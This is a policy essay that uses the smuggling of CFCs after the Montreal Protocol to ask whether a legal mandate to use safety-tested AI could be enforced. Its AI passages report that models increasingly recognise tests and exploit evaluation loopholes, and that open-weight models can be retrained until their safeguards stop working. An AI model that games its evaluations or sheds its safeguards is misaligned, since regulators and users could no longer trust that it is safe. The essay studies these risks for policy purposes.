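# Enforcing the use of safe AI when cheaper unsafe versions circulate: evidence from the black market in CFCs

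## What does a mandate to use the safe version require, and when does it pay to break it?

A mandate is a legal duty to make, sell or use only versions of a technology that meet a stated safety standard. Such mandates cover car brakes, electrical wiring and medicines. They become hard to enforce when a product that fails the standard does the same job for less money, because some people will keep selling and buying it. Leakage is the banned version's share of total use after the mandate takes effect.

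Decades of evidence show how people evaded the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that once cooled most of the world's refrigerators. Smugglers moved CFCs across borders for years, and atmospheric scientists later detected secret production by measuring the air. This history raises the question of whether anyone could enforce a law requiring people to use AI systems that meet a safety standard while cheaper systems without safeguards stayed within reach.

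### The ozone treaty and its ten-year gap

CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and cost little to make. Manufacturers put them into refrigerators and air conditioners from the 1930s, and later into aerosol cans and insulating foam. But CFC molecules are stable enough to drift up intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can then destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so thinning it leads to more skin cancer and eye disease, and damages crops and wildlife.

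Governments responded in 1987 with the Montreal Protocol. It first covered five CFCs and three halons, related gases used to put out fires, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime undercover. Developed countries at first had only to halve their CFC production by 2000, according to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, but the treaty let its members speed up the schedule by "adjustment", without a new round of ratification. They soon did, and the deadline for ending CFCs in SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures* is the end of 1995 for developed countries and 2010 for developing ones.

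The treaty restricts production and "consumption", which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. Vikaspedia's *World Ozone Day* notes that the treaty does not forbid the use of old or recycled gas after the deadline. A driver whose car air conditioner ran on CFC-12 could therefore keep it and have it refilled. Equipment already in use that depends on the banned version is called the installed stock, and it sustained demand after the legal supply of new gas had stopped.

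Substitutes made the schedule tolerable because countries could ban CFCs without giving up refrigeration. The chemical industry offered HCFCs, which do less harm to ozone, and then HFCs, which do none. The treaty later controlled HCFCs too, because they still damage ozone, and in the 2016 Kigali Amendment its members agreed to phase down HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. So the product that met the standard in one decade failed it in the next. The treaty has nonetheless removed more than 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026). Although weather made this year's ozone loss greater, NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, reports that the long-term recovery is on track.

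The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP)'s text of *Article 5* lets a developing country delay compliance by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs" if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled gases per person. It also ties these countries' ability to comply to money and technology from richer members. The delay was justified as fair because these countries had used little of the gases and had less means to replace them. They could also raise their use before their own limits began, according to IISD's *Summary report, 8–12 November 2010* (2010).

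The grace period left a large legal supply of CFCs in some countries after others had closed their markets. China's CFC output rose from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. In the later 1990s, a kilogram of CFC-12 cost $2 in China and sold for $35 in the European Union to buyers who thought it was recycled. Smuggling ran to thousands of tonnes a year. Even so, the agency, which has investigated the smuggling for three decades, still considers the split schedules fundamental to the treaty's success. A single deadline might have reduced smuggling but left the treaty with far fewer members.

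### What an AI mandate would say, and to whom

Researchers usually call an AI system "aligned" when it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. A law cannot use that definition, because inspectors cannot observe what a system is pursuing. It has to define an aligned system as one that meets a stated standard of safe behaviour and safeguards. The standard might list tests the system must pass, requests it must refuse, and protections its operator must keep switched on.

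This narrower definition makes a mandate possible but limits what it can achieve. The Montreal Protocol lists specific molecules, and a cylinder either contains CFC-12 or does not, whereas a behavioural standard for AI depends on the quality of its tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A system could therefore meet the legal standard and still be unsafe, and even perfect enforcement would ensure only that everyone used systems that had passed the tests. Little law of this type exists yet. The report describes most risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to make some practices legal requirements.

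A mandate can bind four parties, and a great deal depends on which of them it names.

The developer trains the AI model, as a chemical company makes a gas. Developers of the most capable models are a few large firms with offices and bank accounts, so a regulator can find them. Importers and wholesalers distribute gases, while AI distributors may be cloud companies, app stores or websites that host models for download. Professional users include garages that refill air conditioners, and hospitals and banks that build AI models into their services. They keep records that an inspector can check, and often hold licences that they could lose. Private individuals use the product in a car or on a laptop. They are by far the most numerous group, and checking on them means looking inside homes and personal devices.

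European law on HFCs puts most of the duty on importers, who need a quota, which is a share of the amount that may legally enter the market that year. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, once the gas is inside the EU, nobody further down the supply chain has to show that a quota covered it. An illegal cylinder that gets past the border is therefore very hard to tell from a legal one. In 2021, Germany changed its law to require this proof from every seller and user of bulk gas.

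With AI, the reach of a duty also depends on how the developer releases the model. A trained model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can watch for abuse, correct faults or close an account, so a duty on the provider covers every customer for as long as the service runs. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can turn a copy into a stripped model by retraining it until its safeguards stop working. A duty on the developer of an open-weight model therefore has its main effect before release, and enforcement afterwards falls on distributors and users.

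### When breaking the rule pays the seller

Take a seller who will gain G from an illegal consignment if nobody detects it and lose F if the authorities catch it. Write p for the chance of capture. The seller's average return is

(1 − p) × G − p × F

and this falls below zero only when

p > G / (G + F).

Anyone who cares only about money will go ahead whenever the chance of capture is lower than that.

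HFC smuggling provides real figures for the formula. In 2020 a representative of Koura, an HFC producer, put the potential profit on one shipment into the EU at €200,000 and the fine at as little as €5,000, figures that the Environmental Investigation Agency repeats. With these figures the threshold is 200,000 / 205,000, or about 98 per cent, so customs officers would have to catch almost every shipment to make smuggling unprofitable. Koura loses sales to smugglers and had a reason to make the trade look lucrative, and €5,000 was the bottom of the range. But halving the profit only lowers the threshold to 95 per cent. The size of the fine matters more. If officers catch one shipment in ten, the fine has to exceed nine times the profit, here €1.8 million, to make smuggling unprofitable.

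The EU has since moved in that direction with *Regulation (EU) 2024/573* (2024), which requires the maximum fine for unlawful trade to be at least five times the market value of the goods, and at least eight times for a repeat offence within five years. Profit on a sale cannot exceed the price, so a fine of five times the value would lower the threshold to at most 17 per cent, and a fine of eight times to at most 11 per cent. Those are much more realistic targets. However, the regulation only sets how high the maximum fine must be, and an authority may still impose far less. After undercover work in Italy in 2025, the Environmental Investigation Agency judged that penalties were not yet an effective deterrent. This is early evidence, as member states had until the end of 2025 to notify their new rules.

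The formula leaves out a good deal, and the omissions do not all push the same way.

A smuggler stopped at the border also loses the cargo. VASA's *Trade in illegal refrigerant hits hard*, from an Australian trade association, describes nine tonnes of HFCs, worth $164,000, that Italian officials seized in 2020. Adding a loss of about €150,000 to Koura's €5,000 fine lowers the threshold from 98 to 56 per cent. (This overstates the loss, since smugglers pay less for gas than its market value.) A seller caught only after the sale has already banked the profit, so the trade stops paying only if p × F exceeds G. With a €5,000 fine and a €200,000 profit, the trade would pay even if capture were certain. Seizure would be a weak threat to someone who distributes a stripped AI model, because a replacement copy costs almost nothing. Some people who post such models may not be after money, which makes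 G hard to estimate.

Prison is hard to value in euros. It also punishes a person, whereas a fine may fall on a company that its owner can wind up. A Florida shipping manager got five years for importing CFCs in the 1990s, which presumably deterred others in the trade more than a €5,000 fine would have. Reputation matters more to some sellers than to others, because an established wholesaler can lose its customers and its quota, while a shell company set up last month has neither.

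A smuggler who sends ten shipments and loses one makes €1.8 million and pays a €5,000 fine, which is a minor business expense. Getting caught deters further smuggling only if it leads to closer inspection, a steeper penalty next time, or a ban from the trade.

The value of p is the chance that a smuggler is punished, and detection is only part of that. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *We expose illegal refrigerant trade in Europe* reports that prosecutions and financial penalties are rare and usually out of proportion to the profits. In *Breaking the black market chain*, Smith (2020), a Koura director, complains that enforcement varies widely between member states. Smugglers can choose where to enter, and many bring HFCs in through Bulgaria or Romania and then sell them across the EU. The relevant p is therefore the one at the border with the weakest enforcement.

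### When it pays the buyer, and which buyers care about price

Buyers face a similar calculation with more terms. The full cost of the safe version is its purchase price plus the expense of converting equipment and any quality lost in the switch. The full cost of the banned version is its purchase price plus the risk that the goods are bad and the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty. The price gap is the full cost of the safe version minus that of the banned one, and breaking the rule pays as long as the gap is positive.

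The Environmental Investigation Agency calculated that in mid-2025 the quota alone added about €62 to the cost of a kilogram of R404A, an HFC blend common in commercial refrigeration. An illegal seller avoids that cost, which comes to €620 on a ten-kilogram cylinder, and can share the saving with the customer. If the customer received all of it and had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being punished, the penalty would have to exceed €62,000 to outweigh the saving on one cylinder. The German broadcaster DW found smuggled cylinders online for €180 to €250, prices that legal sellers could not match.

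The risk of poor quality deters some buyers from the black market. In December 2025 Canadian authorities warned of counterfeit refrigerant cylinders that contained chloromethane, which is highly flammable, corrodes equipment and can damage the nervous system. A garage that buys from an anonymous online seller has nobody to complain to if the refrigerant is bad, and the same would be true of a company that built its services on a model of unknown origin stripped of its safeguards.

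Many buyers do not know what they are buying, although the argument so far assumes that they do. A 2019 survey of car repair shops by the German state of Hessen, cited by the Environmental Investigation Agency, found that about a quarter of one common HFC in use was illegal and that 68 per cent of respondents did not know whether a quota covered their gas. A penalty cannot deter buyers who believe the purchase is lawful, though it may at most push them to ask for documents.

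Most people who knowingly bought smuggled CFCs wanted cold air or cold food, and would have taken any gas that provided it at the same total cost. They bought the banned gas because it was cheaper. For these buyers, a smaller price gap works as well as a larger fine, and a government can shrink the gap by subsidising conversion or waiting for substitutes to get cheaper.

Other buyers want something that only the banned version can do. With CFCs and halons, most of these buyers had legitimate uses, such as making asthma inhalers or running halon fire systems on submarines and aircraft. The treaty allowed exemptions for essential uses that had no acceptable substitute, so these buyers had little reason to turn to smugglers.

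Some people may want an unsafe AI model because it lacks safeguards. Bengio and colleagues document the use of AI for fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A person who wants that help will not accept a model that refuses, even if it is free. Subsidies and better products do not reduce this demand, so a government can only make the banned version hard to get and risky to use. Some people with lawful reasons, such as security researchers who study attacks, would also want unrestricted systems, and a mandate would probably need an equivalent of the essential-use exemption for them.

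## How did the black market in CFCs work, and how large was it?

The main customers for smuggled CFCs were garages that serviced old cars. The Associated Press reported in January 1997, a year after the 1995 deadline, that an estimated 80 million American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. Car air conditioners leak and need refilling. Refilling them with old or recycled gas was still legal, so a mechanic with a cylinder of CFC-12 did not look suspicious.

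Owners could convert the car to a substitute instead. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) puts the cost at $200 to $800, depending on the model year. Even at the $13 to $20 a pound that smuggled CFC-12 fetched in early 1997, the gas to refill a typical system, roughly three pounds, cost only $40 to $60. The cheapest conversion would have paid for itself on a single refill only if the gas had cost nearly $70 a pound. Few people would spend several hundred dollars on a car they expected to scrap in a few years.

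According to DeSombre, a garage with smuggled CFCs could charge much less for a refill and still make up to $2,000 on a canister. Large industrial users mostly avoided smuggled CFCs, because impure gas could damage expensive cooling equipment and they did not want trouble with the tax authorities.

### The tax and the price of CFC-12

American tax policy made smuggling more profitable. From 1990 the US charged an excise tax on every pound of new CFCs that a company made or imported. Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) paper, gives the rate as $1.37 a pound in 1990, $1.67 in 1992 and $3.35 in 1993, rising to $4.35 in 1994 and $5.35 in 1995, and then by 45 cents a year. The IRS's *Form 6627 Environmental Taxes* (1996) lists $5.80 for 1996. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's figures of $3.10 for 1995 and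 $4.90 for 1996 are too low. The first probably comes from the original schedule, which Congress replaced with a steeper one in 1992.

By October 1994 the tax was more than twice the cost of producing CFCs, according to an industry representative at a press conference reported by the trade paper ACHR News. A smuggler who evaded the tax could undercut every legal seller of new gas and still keep most of the money saved. Buyers could also spot contraband by its price. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned them against buying refrigerant priced below $4.35 a pound, because anyone who had paid the tax would lose money selling it for less.

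DeSombre reports that the tax had tripled the US price of many ozone-depleting substances by the mid-1990s, which made substitutes cheaper for most industrial uses. Some analysts credit the tax more than the regulations for the phase-out. The tax moved law-abiding firms off CFCs, but it also made smuggling more profitable. Smuggling then weakened the tax's effect by keeping CFCs cheap, and in 1997 the head of the EPA complained that black-market CFCs were delaying the switch to substitutes in cars.

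Europe's experience suggests that a black market could arise without a heavy tax. CFC taxes and prices were both lower in Europe than in the US. Duncan Brack, a researcher quoted in India Environment Portal's *It comes and it goes* (1997), said in October 1996 that CFC-12 had become twelve times more expensive in the US since the phase-out but only three or four times more expensive in Europe, where the ban had come a year earlier. Smuggling into Europe was still profitable because the gas was so cheap at its source, selling for less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico.

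### How the gas got in

Smugglers mostly disguised their CFCs as legal trade. The easiest way was to call the gas recycled, because the treaty's limits did not apply to recycled gas. Used and new CFC-12 are the same molecule and differ only in the oil, moisture and other contaminants that used gas picks up, so a seller could label new gas as recycled and, if necessary, contaminate it to match. Some of these claims were implausible. In 1995 the European Commission licensed one British company to import 2,000 tonnes of recycled CFCs from Russia, the Environmental Investigation Agency reports, although Russia was still making new CFCs and had no incentives to recover old ones. The Independent, a British newspaper, reported that in another case the Commission had approved 500 tonnes from Russia for the year, but British trade statistics recorded 3,800 tonnes in the first six months. The Dutch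 authorities decided that they could not reliably tell new gas from recycled and banned imports of both from January 1995.

Smugglers also declared CFC-12 as HCFC-22 or HFC-134a, refrigerants that were still legal, and packed it in matching cylinders. Some put a layer of genuine HCFC cylinders by the container door, so that an officer who tested the nearest one would find nothing wrong. By 1998, false labelling had replaced the recycling claim as the main way of getting Chinese CFCs into the EU. One Chinese company told the agency's undercover investigators that it had supplied an Italian buyer with about six containers a year since 1995.

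In the US, many smugglers exploited transit rules. CFCs bound for Latin America or the Caribbean, where they were legal, could pass through American ports untaxed. Smugglers filed papers for the onward journey and then sold the gas in the US. One Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes this way. Others exported cylinders filled with sand and used the export records to justify importing more gas. Both frauds depended on nobody checking with the declared destination that the CFCs had arrived.

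When enforcement tightened in Florida, some of the trade moved west to the land border with Mexico. The head of US Customs told the Associated Press that he had seen almost the same pattern with drugs.

### The American prosecutions

US Customs and other agencies targeted the Florida trade in Operation Cool Breeze. Most of the gas they found had come from Russia through brokers in Europe. One prosecutor said CFCs were second only to cocaine in value among contraband entering the port of Miami.

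The first indictment for CFC smuggling under the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, charged two people with bringing in 100 tons of CFC-12. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* (1994), is dated Wednesday 18 January 1994, but the indictment must date from January 1995, because 18 January 1994 was a Tuesday and the release number begins with 95. Later in 1995, a court imposed the first sentence for CFC smuggling under the Act, which was 22 months in prison and a $6,000 fine.

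The EPA's *Ozone-Depleting Substances on the Black Market* describes a later, much larger case. The president of a refrigerant distributor in Florida pleaded guilty to illegally importing over 8 million pounds (about 3,600 tonnes) of CFCs. He received 37 months in prison and a $375,000 fine, and had to forfeit more than $13 million in assets. The court fined the company over $37 million and put it on probation for five years. The company also faced a possible bill of more than $31 million in back taxes. Its chief financial officer received 30 days in prison and a fine, and its bookkeeper received a fine and probation.

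The fines and forfeiture in that case add up to about $50 million, or a little over $6 for each pound smuggled. Back taxes bring the total to about $10 a pound. The gas cost $2 a pound abroad and sold for at least $13 in the US, a margin of $11 or more, so these payments might not have cancelled the profit at 1997 prices. But a distributor selling in bulk would have earned less than that, and the penalties also included prison terms.

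### The Taifun case

A customer exposed the first big smuggling ring in Europe. Taifun, a small German company near Frankfurt, bought CFC-12 and halon-1301 from a trading company in China. It declared the cargo as R-227, a legal substitute, although nobody in China made R-227 at the time. The gas came through the port of Rotterdam, and Taifun sold it across Europe as recycled material from German military stockpiles.

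A buyer in Belgium became suspicious when a delivery arrived in cylinders with Chinese markings. Tests found no impurities in the gas, so it could not have been recycled. The buyer told the authorities, who intercepted another 150 tonnes at Rotterdam. According to The Independent's *Banned CFCs' racket broken*, investigators concluded that Taifun had brought in 80 containers, each holding twelve one-tonne cylinders. The Environmental Investigation Agency later put the total at 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons over three years. An expert at Germany's environment ministry said officials had long believed smuggling was considerable but had been unable to detect a specific case.

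The Belgian purity test would probably have missed the gas if someone had lowered its purity to match recycled gas. When the agency's investigators posed as buyers in 1997, Taifun's main supplier offered them CFCs with fake recycling certificates. Another Chinese exporter said it would lower the purity for clients who needed an import licence for recycled gas.

In 2001 Taifun's director received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000. The fine came to about €0.23 per kilogram smuggled, compared with roughly $14 per kilogram in fines and forfeiture in the Florida case.

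The gap between $2 a kilogram in China and $35 in the EU shows how little customs could have achieved by seizing cargo alone. Suppose customs seize a share p of everything a smuggler ships. He pays $2 for every kilogram but earns $35 only on those that get through, so he breaks even when

(1 − p) × 35 = 2, which gives p = 33 / 35, or about 94 per cent.

This is the deterrence condition from the previous section, with the lost cargo as the only penalty and transport costs left out. The $35 figure may be too high. The Environmental Investigation Agency took it from a 2008 documentary, but The Independent reported at the time that the remaining CFCs were trading at £6 to £18 a kilogram, or roughly $10 to $29. At those prices the break-even share is between 80 and 93 per cent, still far more than any customs service could seize.

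US customs appears to have seized far too little of the smuggled CFCs to make the trade unprofitable. CFCs cost $2 a pound abroad and $13 to $20 in the US, so smugglers would have stopped making money only if officers had seized 85 to 90 per cent of them. By January 1997 officers had confiscated 1.5 million pounds in total, while officials estimated that 20 million pounds had crossed the border in 1996 alone. Even if all the seizures had taken place in 1996, they would have amounted to less than 8 per cent of that year's estimated total.

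### How much gas was it?

The published estimates cover different places, years and gases, and most were published without a method. The figure for Europe in 1995 and 1996 comes from a market analysis by the Dehon Group, a European company that handled about a third of the CFC business there. Two of the worldwide figures come from *ODS Tracking* (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006), a study for the treaty's members, and *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, published by EFCTC, a trade body for European refrigerant makers.

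| Where and when | Tonnes | Who made or reported the estimate | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 into the US, 1994–95 | 7,500–15,000 over the period | US authorities, in Environmental Investigation Agency | No method given |
| CFCs into the US, 1996 | About 9,100 (20 million pounds) | US officials, in Associated Press | No method given |
| CFCs in Europe, 1995 and 1996 | 8,000, then 6,500 | Dehon Group, in India Environment Portal | Total sales minus legal supply |
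| CFCs in Europe, mid-1990s | 10,000–20,000 a year | Industry analysts, in Environmental Investigation Agency | No method given |
| All ozone-depleting substances worldwide, mid-1990s | Up to 20,000 a year | Brack and colleagues | Calculations in earlier papers, one of them by Brack |
| CFCs worldwide, mid-1990s | Up to 38,000 a year | EFCTC | No method given |

The Dehon estimate is the easiest to check. Analysts estimated total European sales from the company's own sales and its market share. They then subtracted the legal supply from permitted production, stockpiles and recycling, and treated the remainder as smuggled gas. With this method, a small percentage error in either total can become a large percentage error in the difference. If sales were 30,000 tonnes and legal supply 22,000, the difference would be 8,000 tonnes, but if sales were actually 10 per cent lower, it would be only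 5,000. Stockpiles are especially hard to measure because companies had a strong incentive to buy ahead of the ban.

Others inferred smuggling from the behaviour of the market. In Process Engineering's *CFC smuggling ring broken by EU*, an industry representative argued that CFC sales were inexplicably below the expected trend, which pointed to a thriving black market. Low sales could also mean that customers were converting faster than expected or using up their stocks. Prices are better evidence. After the ban, CFC prices in Britain stayed flat or rose slowly, but the price of R502, a CFC refrigerant that Russia did not make, rose rapidly. If old stocks had been keeping the other prices down, R502 should have stayed cheap too, unless dealers had stored much less of it.

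The two American estimates are compatible. The first covers two years, so it implies 3,750 to 7,500 tonnes a year, and smuggling may well have grown after legal production stopped at the end of 1995.

The worldwide figures are harder to reconcile, but for the mid-1990s a total of up to 20,000 tonnes looks more likely than 38,000. The American estimate for 1996 and Dehon's for Europe add up to about 15,600 tonnes, which fits the lower total. Developing countries had no limits on CFCs until 1999, so smugglers had much less reason to supply them. A total of 38,000 tonnes would require the highest estimate for Europe, the full 9,100 tonnes for the US and another 9,000 for smaller markets such as Australia. The Environmental Investigation Agency has used a similar figure in a slide presentation, 40,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s, also without explaining how it was calculated.

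A third figure, 30,000 tonnes a year, appears in Indian press reports that name Russian factories as the main source. Those factories could make 52,700 tonnes a year, about half of it for export, so they could not have supplied 30,000 tonnes even if every exported tonne had been smuggled. Most of the people who gave these figures had some reason to prefer high ones. Refrigerant makers were losing sales of their new substitutes, campaigners wanted tighter rules, and enforcement agencies wanted attention for their work.

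The percentages are less reliable than the tonnages because authors calculate them against different totals. Brack and colleagues compare their 20,000 tonnes with world production and get just over 12 per cent. EFCTC compares 38,000 tonnes with legal trade and gets 20 per cent. Down To Earth's *The ozone piracy* puts smuggled gas at up to 30 per cent of the shrinking American market for CFC-12. Estimates vary even for a single country. Smugglers took about 900 tonnes into India around 1999 and 2000. The Environmental Investigation Agency equates this to 12 per cent of the country's annual consumption, but gives 20 per cent in the 2006 study that it co-wrote.

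None of these percentages measures leakage, because they leave out everyone who had already switched to a substitute. Comparing smuggling with output before the phase-out gives a rough idea of it. CFC production fell from 800,000 tonnes in 1987 to 156,000 in 1996, according to India Environment Portal. Smuggling of 20,000 tonnes a year equalled 13 per cent of world production in 1996, but only 2.5 per cent of world production in 1987. If 38,000 tonnes were smuggled, the shares are 24 and 5 per cent. The black market was therefore large compared with the remaining legal trade but small compared with the quantity that the phase-out had removed. It could still do harm, and DeSombre quotes an American government scientist who warned that a cheating rate of only 10 per cent could keep CFC levels in the stratosphere from falling.

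### What the seizure records add

Seizures are the only part of the trade that anyone has counted directly, and the counts disagree. For 2002 to early 2023, governments reported 559 cases of illegal trade to the treaty's secretariat, totalling about 1,781 tonnes. The Environmental Investigation Agency found public reports of 638 seizures over the same period, totalling 5,866 tonnes. These totals include HFCs as well as ozone-depleting substances.

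The agency recorded only 14 per cent more cases than governments did, but more than three times the weight. Its average seizure weighs about nine tonnes and theirs about three. This is partly because governments report voluntarily, and the treaty's members asked them for fully proved cases, which excludes seizures still before the courts. The Ozone Secretariat's *Compilation of information provided by parties on illegal trade in controlled substances* (2026) notes that some governments also leave out the weight. The agency's method has the opposite bias, towards large seizures, because a customs service is more likely to publicise a full container than a few cylinders in a van.

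By April 2026 the official count had almost doubled to 1,107 cases and about 3,700 tonnes. Governments had submitted 321 of those cases in the previous twelve months. Eleven countries account for more than 80 per cent of the total, and Bulgaria has reported more cases than the United States. Because reporting is so uneven, a rise in the count may reflect only more reporting, not more smuggling.

Both records fall far short of the likely size of the trade. EFCTC cites a 2006 UN estimate that smugglers were taking up to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs a year into developing countries. The Environmental Investigation Agency's record of two decades of known seizures worldwide totals 4,897 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, about a third of that estimate for a single year.

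## What reduced the illegal trade in CFCs, and why did it return with HFCs?

By 2006 smugglers had lost most of their business in the United States and Europe and had found new customers in developing countries. In October 2001, Clark and Newman had already written in *Unfinished Business*, a field report for the Environmental Investigation Agency, that the US and EU had largely curbed large-scale smuggling. But it was growing in developing countries, where the treaty had capped CFC use at its 1995 to 1997 average since July 1999.

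Nobody published yearly estimates of the illegal trade for roughly 1997 to 2001, when it fell in America and Europe. The best available test of each possible cause is therefore whether its timing and location match the decline.

### Prosecutions and old cars

In 1995 the US set up a task force of the FBI, customs, the EPA and the Department of Justice. From 1998 to mid-2003 it won convictions or guilty pleas from 119 defendants, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. Courts imposed $40 million in fines, $30 million in restitution and a total of 76 years in prison, an average of nearly $600,000 and eight months per defendant.

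Officers seized 900 tonnes of CFCs over the same five and a half years, or about 160 tonnes a year. That is less than 2 per cent of the 9,100 tonnes that officials thought had entered the country in 1996. If the task force reduced smuggling, it did so mainly by making people afraid of prison and large fines.

The agency credits the prosecutions with deterring smugglers, and the timing fits. Welch (2017), in the law review article *HFC Smuggling*, also concludes that the US largely defeated the black market, though only after a delay that further damaged the ozone layer. But demand was falling over the same years. New cars no longer used CFC-12, so the number of American cars that still ran on it, 80 million in January 1997, could only fall. If owners had scrapped or converted a tenth of the remainder each year, about 47 million would have been left five years later, and demand would have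 dropped by about 40 per cent even without any arrests.

Some evidence suggests that ageing cars were not the whole explanation. In 2003 a trader in Singapore told the agency's undercover investigators about a scheme in which smugglers brought new CFCs into South Africa, put them briefly into cooling equipment at mines, and sold them to the US as recycled gas at a huge mark-up. The US responded by refusing to license any more "recycled" CFCs from South Africa. Smugglers who went to that much trouble must still have had American buyers, so enforcement was probably holding back part of the remaining demand.

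Cheap substitutes did more to reduce the illegal trade in the US than in poorer countries. In Malaysia, around 2000, a 13.6-kilogram cylinder of the substitute HFC-134a sold for $90 and one of CFC-12 for $40. At $6.60 a kilogram, HFC-134a cost less than a quarter of what smuggled CFC-12 had sold for in the US in 1997. If American prices for HFC-134a were similar, only the cost of conversion kept drivers on CFC-12, and they avoided that cost when they replaced the car. In South-East Asia, CFC-12 was still cheaper, and Clark and Newman report that some people in the Philippines even converted car air conditioners from HFC-134a back to CFC-12.

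### Europe's ban on use

Smuggling also fell in Europe. The EU's ban on selling and using CFCs and halons, which took effect in October 2000 with exemptions for a few essential uses, is a more likely cause than fear of prison. The first trafficking case to reach a court there ended in 2001 with the suspended sentence for Taifun's director. Before the ban, an inspector who found CFC-12 on sale had to show that it was new and not recycled. Afterwards, almost any CFC-12 on sale was illegal.

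Clark and Newman agree that the ban made the black market easier to spot, although they had heard that Danish companies found CFC-12 from Lithuania, Poland and Russia in cylinders labelled as HCFC-22.

Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, after foreign donors paid its factories to close. Russian CFCs had supplied most of the Florida trade, so the closure probably helped reduce smuggling into the US, but smuggling there seems to have started falling earlier. The closure mattered less to Europe, where China had become the main source by the late 1990s. The EU ban and the Russian closure came within three months of each other, in the middle of the American prosecutions, and the surviving figures are too sparse to separate the effects of the three.

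The treaty's limits on trade with non-members are easier to rule out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. This gave countries a strong reason to join, because those that stayed out would lose most of their suppliers and customers. But Russia, China, India and the US were all members when smuggling peaked.

### Licences, and how Nepal came to import so much gas

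In 1997 the treaty's members agreed to an amendment requiring each of them to license imports and exports of controlled gases, whether new, used or recycled. Licensing lets customs seize a shipment simply because its owner has no licence for it. The system was not due to start until 2000 for most substances, and only 63 countries had ratified the amendment by August 2001, so it came too late to explain much of the fall in illegal trade in the US and Europe.

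Licensing also produces mirror data, the exporter's and the importer's records of the same trade, which investigators can compare. If a European country records 100 tonnes of CFCs leaving for Latin America and the destination records nothing arriving, the gas has gone missing on the way. The transit fraud in Florida would have left such a gap. A false label may not leave one, because both countries can record the same shipment of CFC-12 as HCFC-22.

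Smugglers also moved CFCs through Nepal. Nepal has no coast, so its CFCs landed at Indian ports, where customs officers sealed the containers for the journey by road. Nepalese officials opened the containers after they crossed the border and recorded the contents as imports. Between January 1999 and June 2000, Nepal declared imports of about 420 tonnes, although it used only about 50 tonnes a year. Normal use over those 18 months would have been about 75 tonnes, which leaves about 345 tonnes unexplained.

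Most of the surplus went back to India. Smugglers hid the cylinders in sacks and moved them across the border on handcarts, in rickshaws and on public buses. They were avoiding India's import tax, which was 54 per cent, compared with Nepal's 5 per cent. Gas worth 100 rupees before tax cost 154 rupees through an Indian port but 105 through Nepal, a saving of almost a third before the cost of smuggling. The tax was meant to protect Indian companies that still made CFCs.

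Mirror data alone would probably have missed this trade. The gas did reach Nepal, so the exporter's records and Nepal's could agree, and neither Nepal nor India recorded the journey back. Comparing Nepal's imports with what the country could plausibly use exposed the fraud. Even then, 345 tonnes is well under half of the 880 tonnes that smugglers were thought to have taken into India over roughly the same period. Other gas came through Bangladesh or entered Indian ports under false declarations.

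Nepal introduced import licences in February 2001 and limited that year's imports to 26 tonnes. In the week between the cabinet's approval of the rules and their publication, traders opened letters of credit for 368 tonnes, more than Nepal planned to allow over the next ten years. On the Indian side, one customs officer confiscated 676 cylinders in a year, or about nine tonnes if all were the usual 13.6-kilogram size.

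### Corruption and the official figures

Licensing depends on reliable officials to issue and check the licences. *Environmental crime and corruption* (2015), published by the anti-corruption research centre U4, lists forged trade certificates, false customs clearance and the issuing of licences among the ways corruption helps environmental crime. According to Clark and Newman, Pakistan's commerce ministry authorised CFC imports by companies that had never dealt in refrigerants.

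Corruption can also make a country appear more compliant than it is. The treaty measures compliance by the production and trade that members report, which leaves out smuggled gas. A country with corrupt customs officers could report a steep fall in CFC imports while its garages kept using CFCs. Low reported imports are therefore weak evidence of compliance in a country with high import taxes, widespread bribery and weak courts, and better evidence in one with low taxes and honest officials.

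Research on ordinary customs fraud supports this. *Determinants and Pervasiveness of the Evasion of Customs Duties* (2010), a working paper from the French research centre CEPII, estimates how much duty importers evade by comparing the exports one country records with the imports its trading partner records. Evasion rises with the tariff, but less steeply in countries with better institutions, and the rule of law seems to matter most. Practices in the exporting country also affect evasion substantially, so an honest customs service in the importing country can only partly solve the problem.

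Some countries had a reason to overstate their imports. Bangladesh's declared imports of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage they do, rose from 181 tonnes in 1994 to 832 tonnes in 1997. Because the treaty based its limits on average use in 1995 to 1997, the increase entitled Bangladesh to import more than it needed for years afterwards. Clark and Newman expected the surplus to end up on the black market.

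### Checks between governments

Since 2006 governments have been able to compare licences before a shipment leaves, through a voluntary system called informal prior informed consent (iPIC). An official in the exporting country can ask whether the importing country has approved the cargo. The system began too late to affect the first wave of smuggling, but it may have helped since. The Environmental Investigation Agency says iPIC checks reported for a 2019 customs award prevented more than 2,000 tonnes of illegal trade between 11 countries.

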